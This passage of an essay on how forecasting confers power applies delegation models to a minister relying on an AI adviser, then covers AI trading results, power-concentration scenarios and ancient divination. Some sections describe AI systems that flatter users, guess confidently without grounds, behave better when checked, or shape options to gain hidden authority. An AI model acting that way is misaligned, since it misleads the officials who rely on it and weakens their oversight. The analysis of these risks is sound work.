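Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of €1 billion, the widths are €3 billion and €7 billion, and there is no room for a third range. With half that bias there can be three ranges, and with a bias of €2.5 billion or more he can tell her nothing that she should believe. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that honest communication of this kind always consists of naming a range, and that the decision-maker learns more when the two parties' aims are closer. In a *Corrigendum* to the paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof but confirmed the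 theorem.

The adviser does not gain from his bias here, because the minister allows for it and provides the right amount on average. Both would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth. His expertise gives him little control because he cannot convey much of what he knows in a form she can trust.

### When to hand over the decision

She could instead let the adviser choose the amount. She knows he would provide €1 billion too much every time, which gives an average squared error of 1. If she keeps the decision and listens to his two messages, the average squared error is about 3.1, and if she ignores him and always provides €5 billion, it is about 8.3. She therefore does best by giving up the decision.

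*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed more generally that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over asking for his advice, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. In the example, delegation is better until the adviser's bias reaches about €2.9 billion, after which she would do better to decide alone. If she already knew the need to within €5 billion, that limit would be about €1.4 billion. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because an adviser who fears a veto proposes what will pass rather than what the facts call for.

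The result might support handing rescues over to the best forecaster when ministers are choosing an amount, but it does not apply to a plain yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, analysed a principal who must accept or reject a project and an agent who favours acceptance. When the principal has no information of her own and the agent's bias is small, she always follows his recommendation, and the outcome is the same as if she had delegated. When his bias is large and she would otherwise have said no, she ignores him, and delegating would have been worse. If she would have said yes without him, she can always use his advice, because a recommendation to reject is convincing from someone who favours acceptance.

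A minister who must decide only whether to rescue the bank therefore gains nothing by signing away her right to decide, even if the adviser makes the decision in practice. She also has a reason to keep some examiners, who give her information of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues found that a decision-maker with some information does strictly better by asking for advice than by delegating. She follows the recommendation when her own evidence is inconclusive and overrides it when her evidence points strongly against it.

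### When the adviser is an AI system

A forecasting system has no obvious private benefit, because it does not want a promotion or a bank to run, but in the model *b* affects only how hard the agent works and what he reveals. The minister's payoff depends on α, which can be low even if the system wants nothing. If its developers trained it to minimise bank failures, the plan it ranks highest may cost far more than she would be willing to pay. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) note in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that somebody must define the principal's aims and put them into digital form before an AI system can be given the right objective.

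The supplier can have ordinary private benefits. It wants the ministry to renew its contract, and it may have other clients who own the bank's bonds. It also has a reason to overstate the probability of failure if newspapers would blame it for missing a failure but not for an unnecessary rescue. Language models also tend to go along with the user, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* links to reluctance to challenge a request. If a system agrees with whatever plan the minister already favours, α will look high, but she will learn nothing from its agreement.

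A human official investigates less when he expects the minister to overrule him, but a system that is already running does not, so the model fits a finished system badly in this respect too. Suppose *e* stays at 0.95 while the minister keeps studying enough to hold *E* at 0.6. Her payoff is then 0.904, compared with 0.784 if she stops, and the system controls 38% of decisions instead of 85.5%. Leaving the adviser alone no longer has the advantage of making him work harder once a machine replaces him. The minister is still tempted to stop studying, however, because the reward for study is still only 0.24.

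The minister's staff may work less hard because of the system, even if the system itself does not respond to her. Athey and colleagues rebuilt the Aghion–Tirole model with a human agent who has his own aims and an AI system that serves the principal and needs no effort. The better the system is, the less the human investigates, and he investigates even less if the system has the final say. They describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". In one of their examples, staff with no AI system would always find a plan, but their effort falls in proportion to the system's improvement. If α for the staff is 0.8 and the system has the final say, the principal is better off without the system unless it finds the right plan more than 75% of the time. The example shows how a fairly good system can be worse than none, though it is an extreme case because it assumes that unaided staff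 never fail.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that an agent who learns nothing admits it, since a blind proposal might hurt him as well. An AI system may propose a plan even without good grounds for one. In the worked example with the excellent adviser, neither party knows the answer in 4.5% of cases. If the system guesses confidently in those cases and the minister approves its guesses, her gain of 0.024 over the earlier arrangement disappears once they lower her payoff by more than about 0.53 on average, roughly half of what the best plan would bring. A system that says when it does not know is therefore worth more to her than one would judge from its overall accuracy.

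Her right to overrule may be weaker than in the model, too. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that agencies often delegate to AI systems on terms largely set by vendors and standard products. Once a system has replaced the staff who did the work, the agency finds it hard to renegotiate those terms or take the work back. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority over managers, even if they still sign every decision. For example, the minister may reject all three plans a system proposes without learning that there was a fourth.

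### When congruence is unknown

The minister could decide how far to rely on the system if she knew α, but she usually doesn't. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6. The average is 0.75, just below the break-even point of 0.76, so on the earlier figures she should keep the arrangement in which she studies hard.

She would also learn more that way. She cannot see what the plans she rejected would have achieved, so her best evidence about α comes from cases in which she has worked out her own answer and can compare it with the proposal. This happens with probability *Ee*. Over twenty rescues, she would have about six such cases if she studied hard, but only about two if she relied on the excellent adviser. Two matches between the proposal and her own answer would raise the probability that α is 0.9 from 50% to only 69%, while six would raise it to 92%. Relying on the adviser therefore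 leaves her with little new evidence about whether it shares her aims when she most needs to know.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations use Bayesian learning to adjust an AI system's authority continuously instead of fixing it in advance. This is sensible, but the evidence could mislead them, because an adviser might behave better when it expects to be checked. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the agent's beliefs about what the human knows matter for this kind of reason. Uncertainty about the adviser's aims also weakens the case for handing over the decision. Garfagnini and colleagues cite Ottaviani's result that, in Crawford and Sobel's setting, a principal who does not know the adviser's bias does better by asking for advice than by delegating.

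### Rival advisers

A second adviser can restore some of the minister's control. In the earlier example of the excellent adviser with α = 0.8, suppose a rival exposes half of the proposals the minister would not have chosen and proves to her that another plan is better. Her payoff then rises from 0.784 to about 0.87, and the first adviser's share of decisions falls from 85.5% to 77%, although she studies no harder than before. According to the summary of earlier work by Dewatripont and Tirole in *Behavioural feasible set*, advocates give selective information, but competition disciplines them because the losing side can appeal.

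Rival advisers can also help when none of them can prove their claims. Wolitzky describes a case in which two advisers both know the truth and the decision-maker threatens to do something they would both hate if their reports differ. Neither can then gain by lying if the other tells the truth. He warns that the assumption behind this is not necessarily realistic. The threat would work badly for the minister, because two honest forecasting systems might well give different estimates for the same bank, such as 80% and 70%.

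*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering can give the junior one a reason to reveal more. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister then does better by relying on the filtered advice than by delegating the decision, which reverses Dessein's conclusion.

All of these arrangements need advisers whose interests differ, and they fail if the advisers make the same mistakes. Two suppliers that both earn more when the state rescues more banks may compete for the ministry's contract without either arguing against a rescue.

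## How the owners of better forecasts gain power

An adviser needs a minister who will listen, but the owner of a good forecast can also use it without advising anyone or holding public office. If the firm behind the forecasting system had reached its figure of 80% on Friday, it could have bet against the bank's shares that afternoon without calling the ministry. It could also have sold the figure to the bank's rivals or used it to plan its lobbying.

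### Trading profits

Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up claims that its co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American site where people bet on future events. His money would have had to double about every two weeks. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises.

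FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that in August 2025 its system forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. FutureSearch then tracked an imaginary portfolio that bet on the most undervalued shares and against the most overvalued. By May 2026, the portfolio had an annualised alpha of 21%. Alpha is the part of a return left after accounting for exposure to the market, and often to broad types of share, so investors treat it as a sign of skill.

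Both companies sell forecasting, and people hear more about a spectacular win than about the traders who lost their $35. AI traders have done badly in most independent tests. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. On Polymarket, a rival site, they lost only 1.1% on average, but they traded there for a shorter time and could search for promising bets instead of choosing from a fixed list. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two large groups of AI agents trading cryptocurrencies for their users. Neither group could predict which way prices would move, and one lost money.

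In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six small and mid-size language models through three past periods of the American stock market. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Wang also showed how a timing error can make a losing trading rule look profitable. A rule that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news earned 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date. But many of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the rule was trading on news that had not yet been published. When he matched them by the minute of publication, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

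*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) avoided this error by collecting an AI model's ratings of about a thousand American shares each night before trading began. From April 2025 to January 2026, the model's top twenty picks gained about 50%, while the index of those thousand shares gained about 26%. The advantage shrank quickly beyond the top picks, and the shares it rated worst did no worse than the market. The paper is the best independent evidence that an AI system can pick shares, but it is a preliminary draft and covers only nine months.

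None of these tests examined a system like Preseen's. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave their models few tools, and Wang did not use the largest models, so the founders' claims could be true even though an ordinary model loses money. FutureSearch's result is also uncertain. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's extra return by how much that return fluctuates, was 3.1. In Wang's initial runs, the 95% interval for this ratio was typically 3.9 wide. If FutureSearch's uncertainty is similar, its true ratio could be from about 1 to 5.

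### Why thin markets cap the profits

A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability *q* and the contract costs *c* dollars, a buyer can expect to make *q* − *c* dollars before fees. So a forecaster who correctly puts the probability at 70% can't expect to make money if the contract already costs 70 cents. To profit, she has to find contracts the market has mispriced, which is harder than forecasting accurately.

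Her own bets also correct the pricing mistake she is exploiting. Suppose the price is 60 cents, the true probability is 70%, and every $1,000 she spends raises the price by one cent. She should buy until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes $10,000 and gets her about 15,400 contracts. She can expect them to pay about $10,790, a profit of $790, and a billionaire with the same forecast could expect no more than that.

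AI systems get around this limit partly by betting on hundreds of markets a week. The founder who had made the fortune on Kalshi told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't multiply his money by the same factor again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Doing so would have brought him about $100 billion, while all trading on Kalshi and Polymarket in April came to $24.2 billion, according to Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*.

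Mint also reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts. Fewer than 2,000 took 67% of the profits, nearly half a billion dollars since November 2022, or an average of at least about $250,000 each. Many of the winners are firms that buy large streams of data and trade faster than any person could, so their profits may owe as much to speed as to foresight. Some of the money lost goes to people with inside information, which research cannot match. FutureSearch built a trading tool for Kalshi that skips markets with suspected insiders, as well as those on sport and cryptocurrencies.

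The limit on how much a good forecaster can bet may be rising. Chernikova (2026) reports in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that hedge funds are testing models on Kalshi, although an economist thinks that parlays, which combine several bets in one, account for most of the growth. Deeper markets would allow larger bets but would also bring better-equipped rivals.

Selling forecasts may make more money than trading on them. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) quotes one of Mantic's investors as saying that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for its forecasts. The $25 million Mantic raised is about thirteen times Summer's reported winnings. That money is not political power in itself. It could pay for lobbyists, but any bank the minister might have to rescue could afford more of them.

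### Anticipating rivals and officials

A company that predicts a new regulation can lobby before officials have settled the draft, or move its business before the rule takes effect. Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has also worked for the British government, according to the Straits Times.

Suppose a bank's owners can predict that the minister will rescue any bank with more than a 10% chance of failing. They can then take bigger risks, keeping the profits if the bets succeed and leaving the public with much of the loss if they fail. The minister is still following her own rule, but the owners can profit from it. If she had published the rule, they could do this without an AI system.

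Officials can make themselves harder to predict. If a supervisor draws lots each month to decide which one of ten banks to inspect, no forecaster can do better than giving each bank a 10% chance. Competitors can also buy forecasts, and they can infer some of what a company expects from how it acts on its own. Planning also requires conditional forecasts, such as how voters would react to a particular advertisement, and AI systems have been weaker at these.

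### Hadshar on wealth, force and public understanding

Strategic foresight would matter more if it helped people who have it gain other kinds of power. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues this in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She expects that AI could concentrate power in three ways. Some people may use AI to seize control of institutions. Others may become so rich that institutions can no longer restrain them. The public may also lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, which she calls epistemic interference.

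Hadshar worries most about these processes happening together. A group that seizes a government or a leading company can enrich itself and control what the public learns. Wealth buys political influence, which makes seizing power easier. A confused public is less able to stop a group from amassing wealth or seizing power. She thinks epistemic interference would probably not lead to extreme concentration of power by itself.

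In her invented scenario, set in the early 2030s, a US president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. The council that oversees American AI development runs on a system from one of those companies, and the system's economic models predict collapse and defeat by China if the president goes ahead. The proposal is quietly dropped. The president had the formal authority to pursue it, but a company that stood to gain from the merger had supplied the forecasts.

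Information can matter even in a military coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that some coups have succeeded with very few soldiers because the rest of the army believed the plotters had already won. Her colleague Tom Davidson gives direct seizures of power more weight than she does.

Processes that reinforce one another do not always grow without limit. Suppose a 10% lead in wealth buys enough influence to add another 5%, which in turn adds 2.5%, and so on. The lead approaches 20% but never exceeds it. It would grow without limit if each round added at least as much as the one before. Hadshar fears this because AI would turn money into work much faster than hiring does. A billionaire today has to find suitable people and persuade them to cooperate, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With enough computing power, he could immediately make more copies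 of an AI worker. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much each round would add.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants power to become so concentrated, including most people who are powerful now. Qureshi added that armies adopt technology slowly, and that courts and elections exist to prevent this. Hadshar replied that these checks evolved to work at human speed, and that people cannot resist together if they do not see what is happening in time. She also worries that an army that has been slow to adopt AI may suddenly speed up without having learned to vet it. But she thinks existing institutions might cope.

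### Models that others lack

A developer can use a new model before anyone else, and a government may get access before the public. Hadshar expects the powerful to have a lasting advantage over everyone else, because they hold more data, can pay for more computing and may keep the best models for themselves. She thinks money will buy a better understanding of events more easily than it does now, since a rich organisation could set millions of AI copies to work on a question.

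Exclusive access also makes a system hard to check. Hadshar points out that if one supplier is far ahead, its own systems may be the only ones able to check its product. The minister could hire a second supplier to examine the forecast of 80%, but a much weaker system might miss the error.

Rivals, however, have tended to catch up quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models on average. A gap remained in September 2026, when Xiaomi put its new open-weight model at 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, while the leading closed model scored 58. The gap in points does not show how many months Xiaomi needs to close it.

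The forecasting companies have a similar problem. CNA reports that Mantic adapts models that other laboratories built, and its competitors can do the same. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that adding a forecasting company's software to a model improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Several people in the field thought this estimate was too low. But if it is roughly right, a company that stopped improving its software would lose its lead over ordinary models within a year. Anyone can already buy a forecast from one of these systems for $8.

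The value of a few months' lead depends on how quickly its owner can use it. In a financial market, a lead of seconds may be enough. Three months would be plenty for a weekend bank rescue, but would do little for a company lobbying a parliament that takes two years to pass a law. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon, leaving little for ordinary bettors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that he is "a little bit scared" that Russia or China may have better systems.

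A company can trade on a secret forecast, but nobody will defer to a forecaster whose record they cannot see. To gain epistemic authority, the owner has to publish forecasts, which gives away some of the advantage. Private data may give a longer-lasting advantage than a private model, because anyone can download a model, but only people authorized by the bank or the law can see the bank's payment records.

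### Developers as witnesses about AI

Legislators who want to regulate AI need to know what the newest models can do, and the developers know this first. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press headlined its report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*.

Some of the most important facts come only from AI developers. Anthropic reported in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic chose the definition, held the data and used its own models to make the ratings, which it acknowledged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by its own measurements, the company had built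 an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Even if all the figures are accurate, a legislator who heard only about the research intern would probably expect faster change than one who heard only about the interventions. A developer can therefore influence legislators by choosing what to measure and mention, without saying anything false.

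The models of advice in the previous section suggest how far the legislator should believe such testimony. A recommendation is most convincing when it goes against the adviser's known interest. A developer that warns that its own product is dangerous invites regulation, which may hurt its business. But the warning can also attract investors by implying that the product is powerful, and a large company may welcome rules that a smaller rival could not afford to follow. If the legislator does not know whether the developer gains more from exaggerating the danger or from playing it down, she cannot simply correct for its bias.

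The Security Council briefing proves that the two companies had access. To show that they had influence, a researcher would need evidence that some government decided differently because of what they said. The researcher could compare drafts of a resolution or law from before and after the briefing, and check whether the changes matched what the companies requested or what the government already wanted. Evidence that legislators kept a company's claim after an independent test had contradicted it would be especially strong. A change that came after the briefing would prove little by itself, because many other people were lobbying governments about AI that month.

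### When no human owner gains

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without any person or company seizing it, and without any AI system seeking power. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, buy, vote, fight and create. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions need people less and so have less reason to serve them.

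Handing decisions to AI systems can be sensible for each institution that does it. A bank lets an AI system make its lending decisions because its competitors have done so. The ministry then needs AI systems to supervise the bank, and newspapers use AI systems to explain what the ministry did. Anyone who insists on a human decision is slower and pays more. Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to regain it in others. If the economy no longer depends on human work, for instance, people have less leverage over the state.

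One reply is that people would still own the systems, and would keep control of them if the systems really served their owners. A trustworthy assistant could also warn its user that she was losing influence. But an owner who can overrule a system only by going bankrupt has little real authority over it, and warning people separately does not enable them to act together. Whether people would keep control therefore depends on how much they would lose by overruling their systems, and whether they could agree to accept those losses together.

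Another reply is that political influence does not depend only on economic usefulness. Qureshi noted that retired and unemployed people vote in democracies, and governments still look after their interests to some extent. Hadshar agreed that values matter, but answered that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and that AI systems could change what people believe. She drew a comparison with countries that have large oil revenues. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, or because it still relied on taxpayers for most of its revenue. If the second explanation is right, strong institutions may not be enough to preserve democracy in an economy where AI systems produce nearly everything.

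Human work could also become more valuable for a time. Hadshar accepts that AI may replace office work well before manual work, which would give builders and nurses more bargaining power than they have now. They could use that power to demand protections while they still had it.

### Resources, organisation and consent

Well-informed people often have little power. A junior examiner may be the first to see that a bank will fail, but she cannot commit public money, and her superiors may ignore her memo. Superforecasters predicted events better than most people long before AI systems caught up with them. Some have found work at hedge funds, but their skill has not given them control of any government. 80,000 Hours concedes that very good AI does not automatically put its owner in charge of key institutions.

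A forecast can also fail to persuade someone who admires the forecaster. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The blogger's movement had just put its money and energy into this cause. He kept hoping and decided that the question was probably outside the systems' strengths. He may have been right, but a politician could dismiss any unwelcome forecast the same way. He also observed that governments already keep policies that no honest expert supports, so one more expert may make little difference.

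Hadshar argues that AI could supply the organisation that knowledgeable people usually lack. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to operate on that scale today has to persuade many people to help, and those people can refuse or go on strike. If AI systems did the work, a small group would need far less consent from others.

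This is a serious answer, but it depends on AI that can do people's jobs. A system that only forecasts, such as Preseen's bot, can find a badly priced bet but cannot run a ministry or command an army. Until AI can do such work, the owner of the best forecast still has to persuade the minister, the voters or the soldiers.

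## Oracles, court diviners and priesthoods

For many centuries, kings in the ancient Near East consulted diviners before appointing officials or going to war, even though the diviners commanded no soldiers. By modern standards, the diviners' methods could not have predicted the future. Their history therefore helps to separate authority from accuracy, which is hard to do when an adviser has both.

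The same questions apply to divination from a sheep's liver and to a ministry's forecasting system: who may consult it, who interprets the answer, how people explain its failures, and who can overrule it. The answers differed a good deal among Assyria, Delphi, Rome and the Azande of central Africa.

### Reading livers for the Assyrian king

In the seventh century BC, Assyria was the most powerful state in the Near East, and its kings believed that the gods guided them through signs. To put a question to the gods, a diviner sacrificed a sheep and inspected its liver. *Telling the Future* (Maul 2015) describes how the diviner went counter-clockwise around about a dozen parts of the liver, imagining a grid over each and looking for holes, blisters and missing features. The right side stood for support for the king's plan and the left side for opposition to it, so a good sign on the right or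 a bad sign on the left favoured the plan. The diviner then added up the signs, and the king could go ahead if most were favourable.

The questions were precise. In a query reproduced in *Who Will Appear Before the City?*, King Esarhaddon asks about giving a princess in marriage to Bartatua, king of the Scythians. Another, which the online cuneiform collection Oracc publishes as *Will Sin-tabni-uṣur Side with Šamaš-šumu-ukin?*, concerns a man the next king, Assurbanipal, was thinking of appointing. Šamaš-šumu-ukin, Assurbanipal's brother, ruled Babylon and rebelled against him.

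People other than kings also consulted diviners. Beerden (2013), in *Worlds full of signs*, mentions experts who worked "under the city gate" for poorer clients, although a scholar interviewed on the podcast Thin End of the Wedge argues that liver divination may originally have been reserved for kings. But kings tried to monopolise the best divination. According to Maul, they brought the leading diviners to court, made them swear to keep state secrets, and plundered divination tablets in wartime. They also had the old family traditions compiled into official handbooks, which royal diviners had to use.

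The diviners depended on the court in turn. Radner's *The Assyrian King and His Scholars* describes some 1,300 letters and reports in which experts advised Esarhaddon and Assurbanipal, and often influenced the kings' actions. A list from shortly after 671 BC names 36 Mesopotamian experts at court, including seven astrologers and five diviners. Another nine practised foreign traditions, including three who interpreted the flight of birds. With so many experts available, the king could easily replace one who displeased him. When Esarhaddon settled the succession in 672 BC, scholars were among those who had to swear to support it. After losing his position, an exorcist called Urad-Gula complained in a letter that he could not afford a pair of sandals.

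Maul says kings submitted to the diviners' verdicts without dissent. But if they rejected a plan, the king could change a detail and ask again. If half of all livers were favourable, a king who submitted three versions of a plan would get at least one approval seven times out of eight.

Asking the gods again after a refusal may have had benefits. The surviving queries list a plan's steps in detail, and if a revised version passed, everyone inferred that the revised step had caused the refusal. Maul thinks that the king's advisers therefore went back to the parts they had disagreed about, and could discuss them more freely because the objection had come from the gods. A bad omen also gave a few people around the king a chance to suggest that he had done something wrong. When diviners read a coming defeat in the stars, officials checked the army's readiness and food stores, which was sensible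 whether or not the prediction was right.

On this account, a method of prediction can succeed politically without predicting anything, as long as most people believe in it and it rarely prevents sensible decisions. A favourable liver omen could also unite people behind a decision the king had already made. *Before Tea Leaves* (Hallo, 2005) describes Assurbanipal's government as determined to go to war in 652 BC but short of public support until a diviner reported that victory was certain.

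Maul goes further and treats Mesopotamia's long dominance as proof that divination was an effective way to make political decisions. This claim is too strong, because Assyria's neighbours also consulted the gods. If both sides in a war read livers or watched birds, divination cannot easily explain why one of them won.

### The substitute king and the divided diviners

Some omens came unsought, and an eclipse could foretell the king's death. Letters to Esarhaddon show that his court responded by putting another man on the throne, dressing him as king and giving him a consort, while the real king lived in seclusion and his scholars addressed him as "the farmer". After up to a hundred days, the court put the substitute to death, which in a sense fulfilled the omen. One of these substitutes, Damqî, was the son of a high temple official in Babylonia.

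The substitute king ritual made the prediction of a king's death almost impossible to refute, because people could credit the ritual if he survived and the omen if he died. According to a Babylonian chronicle, a much earlier king, Erra-imitti, put a gardener on his throne as a substitute but died in his palace while sipping hot broth, and the gardener kept the throne.

Diviners also had explanations ready for errors in their own work. Assyrian queries often asked the sun god to disregard any fault in the ritual, such as an unclean person nearby or a diviner stumbling over his words. Taken strictly, this request should have left fewer excuses if the answer was wrong, but it also reminded everyone how many things could spoil a reading.

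A damaged text in the voice of Esarhaddon's father, Sennacherib, describes a more serious check. Hayim Tadmor, Benno Landsberger and Simo Parpola edited it in *The Sin of Sargon and Sennacherib's Last Will* (1989). Sennacherib's father, Sargon II, had died on campaign in 705 BC, and nobody had brought his body home for burial. In the text, Sennacherib divides his diviners into three or four groups so that the groups cannot confer, and asks whether his father's sin was to honour Assyria's gods too far above Babylonia's. All the groups say yes. He tells his successor to divide the diviners in the same way.

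If each group had tossed a coin, three groups would all have said yes one time in eight, and four groups one time in sixteen. The groups could have agreed more often than this without being right, because separating experts, as some governments still do, only stops them from conferring. If they examined the same liver and used the same handbook, their agreement would show that they had applied the handbook consistently, not that it was right. They might also have guessed which answer the king wanted, since his question strongly hinted at it.

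The story may not be true. Scholars generally think the text comes from Esarhaddon's reign, when he was rebuilding Babylon after Sennacherib had destroyed it. A story in which several independent groups of experts blamed the neglect of Babylonia's gods would have helped him defend the rebuilding.

### Delphi and the wooden wall

The oracle at Delphi, in central Greece, did not belong to any king. Cities and individuals consulted the god Apollo there, and a local woman known as the Pythia gave his answers. Visitors decided what to do after they went home, so Delphi had much less control over how people used its answers than the Assyrian court had over its diviners.

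The historian Herodotus, writing about fifty years later, says that the Athenians consulted Delphi before the Persian invasion of 480 BC. The Pythia first told their envoys to flee to the ends of the earth. A prominent Delphian advised them to go back as suppliants and ask again. The second reply said that a "wooden wall" alone would not fall, and that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would destroy the children of women.

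The envoys wrote the words down and took them to the Assembly. Some older men thought the wooden wall meant the Acropolis, the city's citadel, because a thorn hedge had once surrounded it. Others thought it meant ships. The professional interpreters of oracles warned that Athens would lose a sea battle at Salamis and advised the people to abandon Attica. The politician Themistocles replied that Apollo would have called the island "cruel" if he had meant that Athenians would die there. The Athenians preferred his interpretation to the experts'. It also suited their preparations, since they had already built a large fleet at his urging.

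Athens and its allies won at Salamis. A few Athenians who trusted the other interpretation had barricaded the Acropolis with doors and planks, and the Persians killed them. People could blame these deaths on the interpretation and leave the oracle's reputation intact. In Herodotus, Delphi defends one of its answers the same way. It had told King Croesus of Lydia that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He attacked and lost his own empire. When he complained, the Pythia replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant.

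Delphi had more influence over questions that could be answered yes or no. Sparta had two kings, and around 491 BC one of them, Cleomenes, wanted to get rid of the other, Demaratus. Leotychidas, a rival of Demaratus, claimed that Demaratus was not the son of the previous king, Ariston. There was some evidence for this, because Ariston had counted the months on his fingers when he heard of the birth and said the child could not be his. The Spartans could not agree, so they asked Delphi, as Cleomenes had suggested. Cleomenes had already won over an influential Delphian called Cobon, who persuaded the Pythia, Perialla, to say that Demaratus was not Ariston's son. Demaratus lost his throne to Leotychidas.

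People usually describe the Perialla affair as bribery, although Herodotus does not say what she received. When the plot came out, Cobon fled Delphi and Perialla lost her office. The Delphians could blame one corrupt woman and keep their oracle. The Spartans let the result of her answer stand, and Leotychidas remained king.

Greek clients could sometimes check an expert's reading. Most could probably recognise a simple sign such as an eagle flying on the right, and members of the elite often knew more. Alexander the Great, for example, knew that a liver without its lobe was a bad omen. Beerden finds that such knowledge was apparently more restricted in Mesopotamia. The general Xenophon had watched so many sacrifices that his diviner, Silanus, did not dare to lie to him about whether the main omens were favourable. But Silanus also reported signs of a plot against Xenophon. Xenophon concluded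 that Silanus knew about the plot because he was planning it. Silanus had been honest about what his client could check and had used the rest for his own purposes.

Even without such knowledge, Greek leaders kept the right to make the final decision. Beerden notes that a decision of the Athenian Assembly was valid whether or not anyone had consulted an oracle. The Greek military writer Aeneas Tacticus advised that diviners should sacrifice on their own account only when a magistrate was present.

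### Bibulus watches the sky

Roman magistrates could use signs against one another. If one of them announced that he was watching the sky, the others were supposed to assume that he would see lightning, which made it improper to hold an assembly. He could therefore delay a vote without seeing any lightning or making a claim about the weather or the future that anyone could check.

In 59 BC, the consul Marcus Calpurnius Bibulus tried to use omens to block the other consul, Julius Caesar. Bibulus had opposed Caesar's law to distribute land, and a crowd of Caesar's supporters had driven him from the Forum and broken his rods of office. He stayed at home for the rest of the year, and Romans joked that the consuls were Julius and Caesar. From home, Bibulus issued notices that he was watching the sky for omens, but Caesar held his assemblies anyway and passed his laws.

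The attempt had a precedent in 91 BC, when the Senate set aside the laws of the tribune Livius Drusus, partly on the ground that he had passed them in defiance of the auspices, the signs that Romans checked before public business. In 58 BC, two officials tried to have the Senate examine Caesar's laws, without result. Cicero later recalled that some opponents had offered to accept the same measures if Caesar passed them again with proper auspices.

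Bibulus may have made a procedural mistake. Historians disagree about whether he had to make his announcement in person at the assembly, which would have been dangerous. But the balance of power probably mattered more. Caesar had the support of Pompey's veterans, who wanted the land. He also headed the college of pontiffs, while Pompey was an augur, one of the priests who advised on such signs. Beerden points out that the Roman elite chose these experts from its own ranks. The Senate could annul a law on their advice, but only if enough senators were willing to face the consequences.

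### The pontiffs' calendar

The Roman pontiffs had legal knowledge that citizens needed. Roman courts heard cases only on certain days, and a person bringing a lawsuit had to use set words. By tradition, the pontiffs kept both the list of days and the required words to themselves, so anyone who wanted to sue had to ask them first.

According to the historian Livy, this ended around 304 BC, when Gnaeus Flavius, a scribe whose father or grandfather had been a slave, published the formulas and put up the calendar on white boards around the Forum. Later writers disagreed about how he got the information. The jurist Pomponius says he stole a book of formulas from the politician Appius Claudius, for whom he worked. Others say he worked out the court days by repeatedly asking about them. The story puzzled Cicero and his friend Atticus, who believed that Rome had published a calendar long before.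 Cicero reasoned that someone must have hidden it again.

Whatever Flavius really did, the story shows how easily such a monopoly can end. Once the list of court days was on the boards, a citizen could read it as well as a pontiff could. A forecast of next month's bank failures, however, goes out of date, and somebody must produce a new one. The nearest modern equivalent to Flavius's act would be publishing the forecasting system itself, and even that would not help people who lacked the data to run it.

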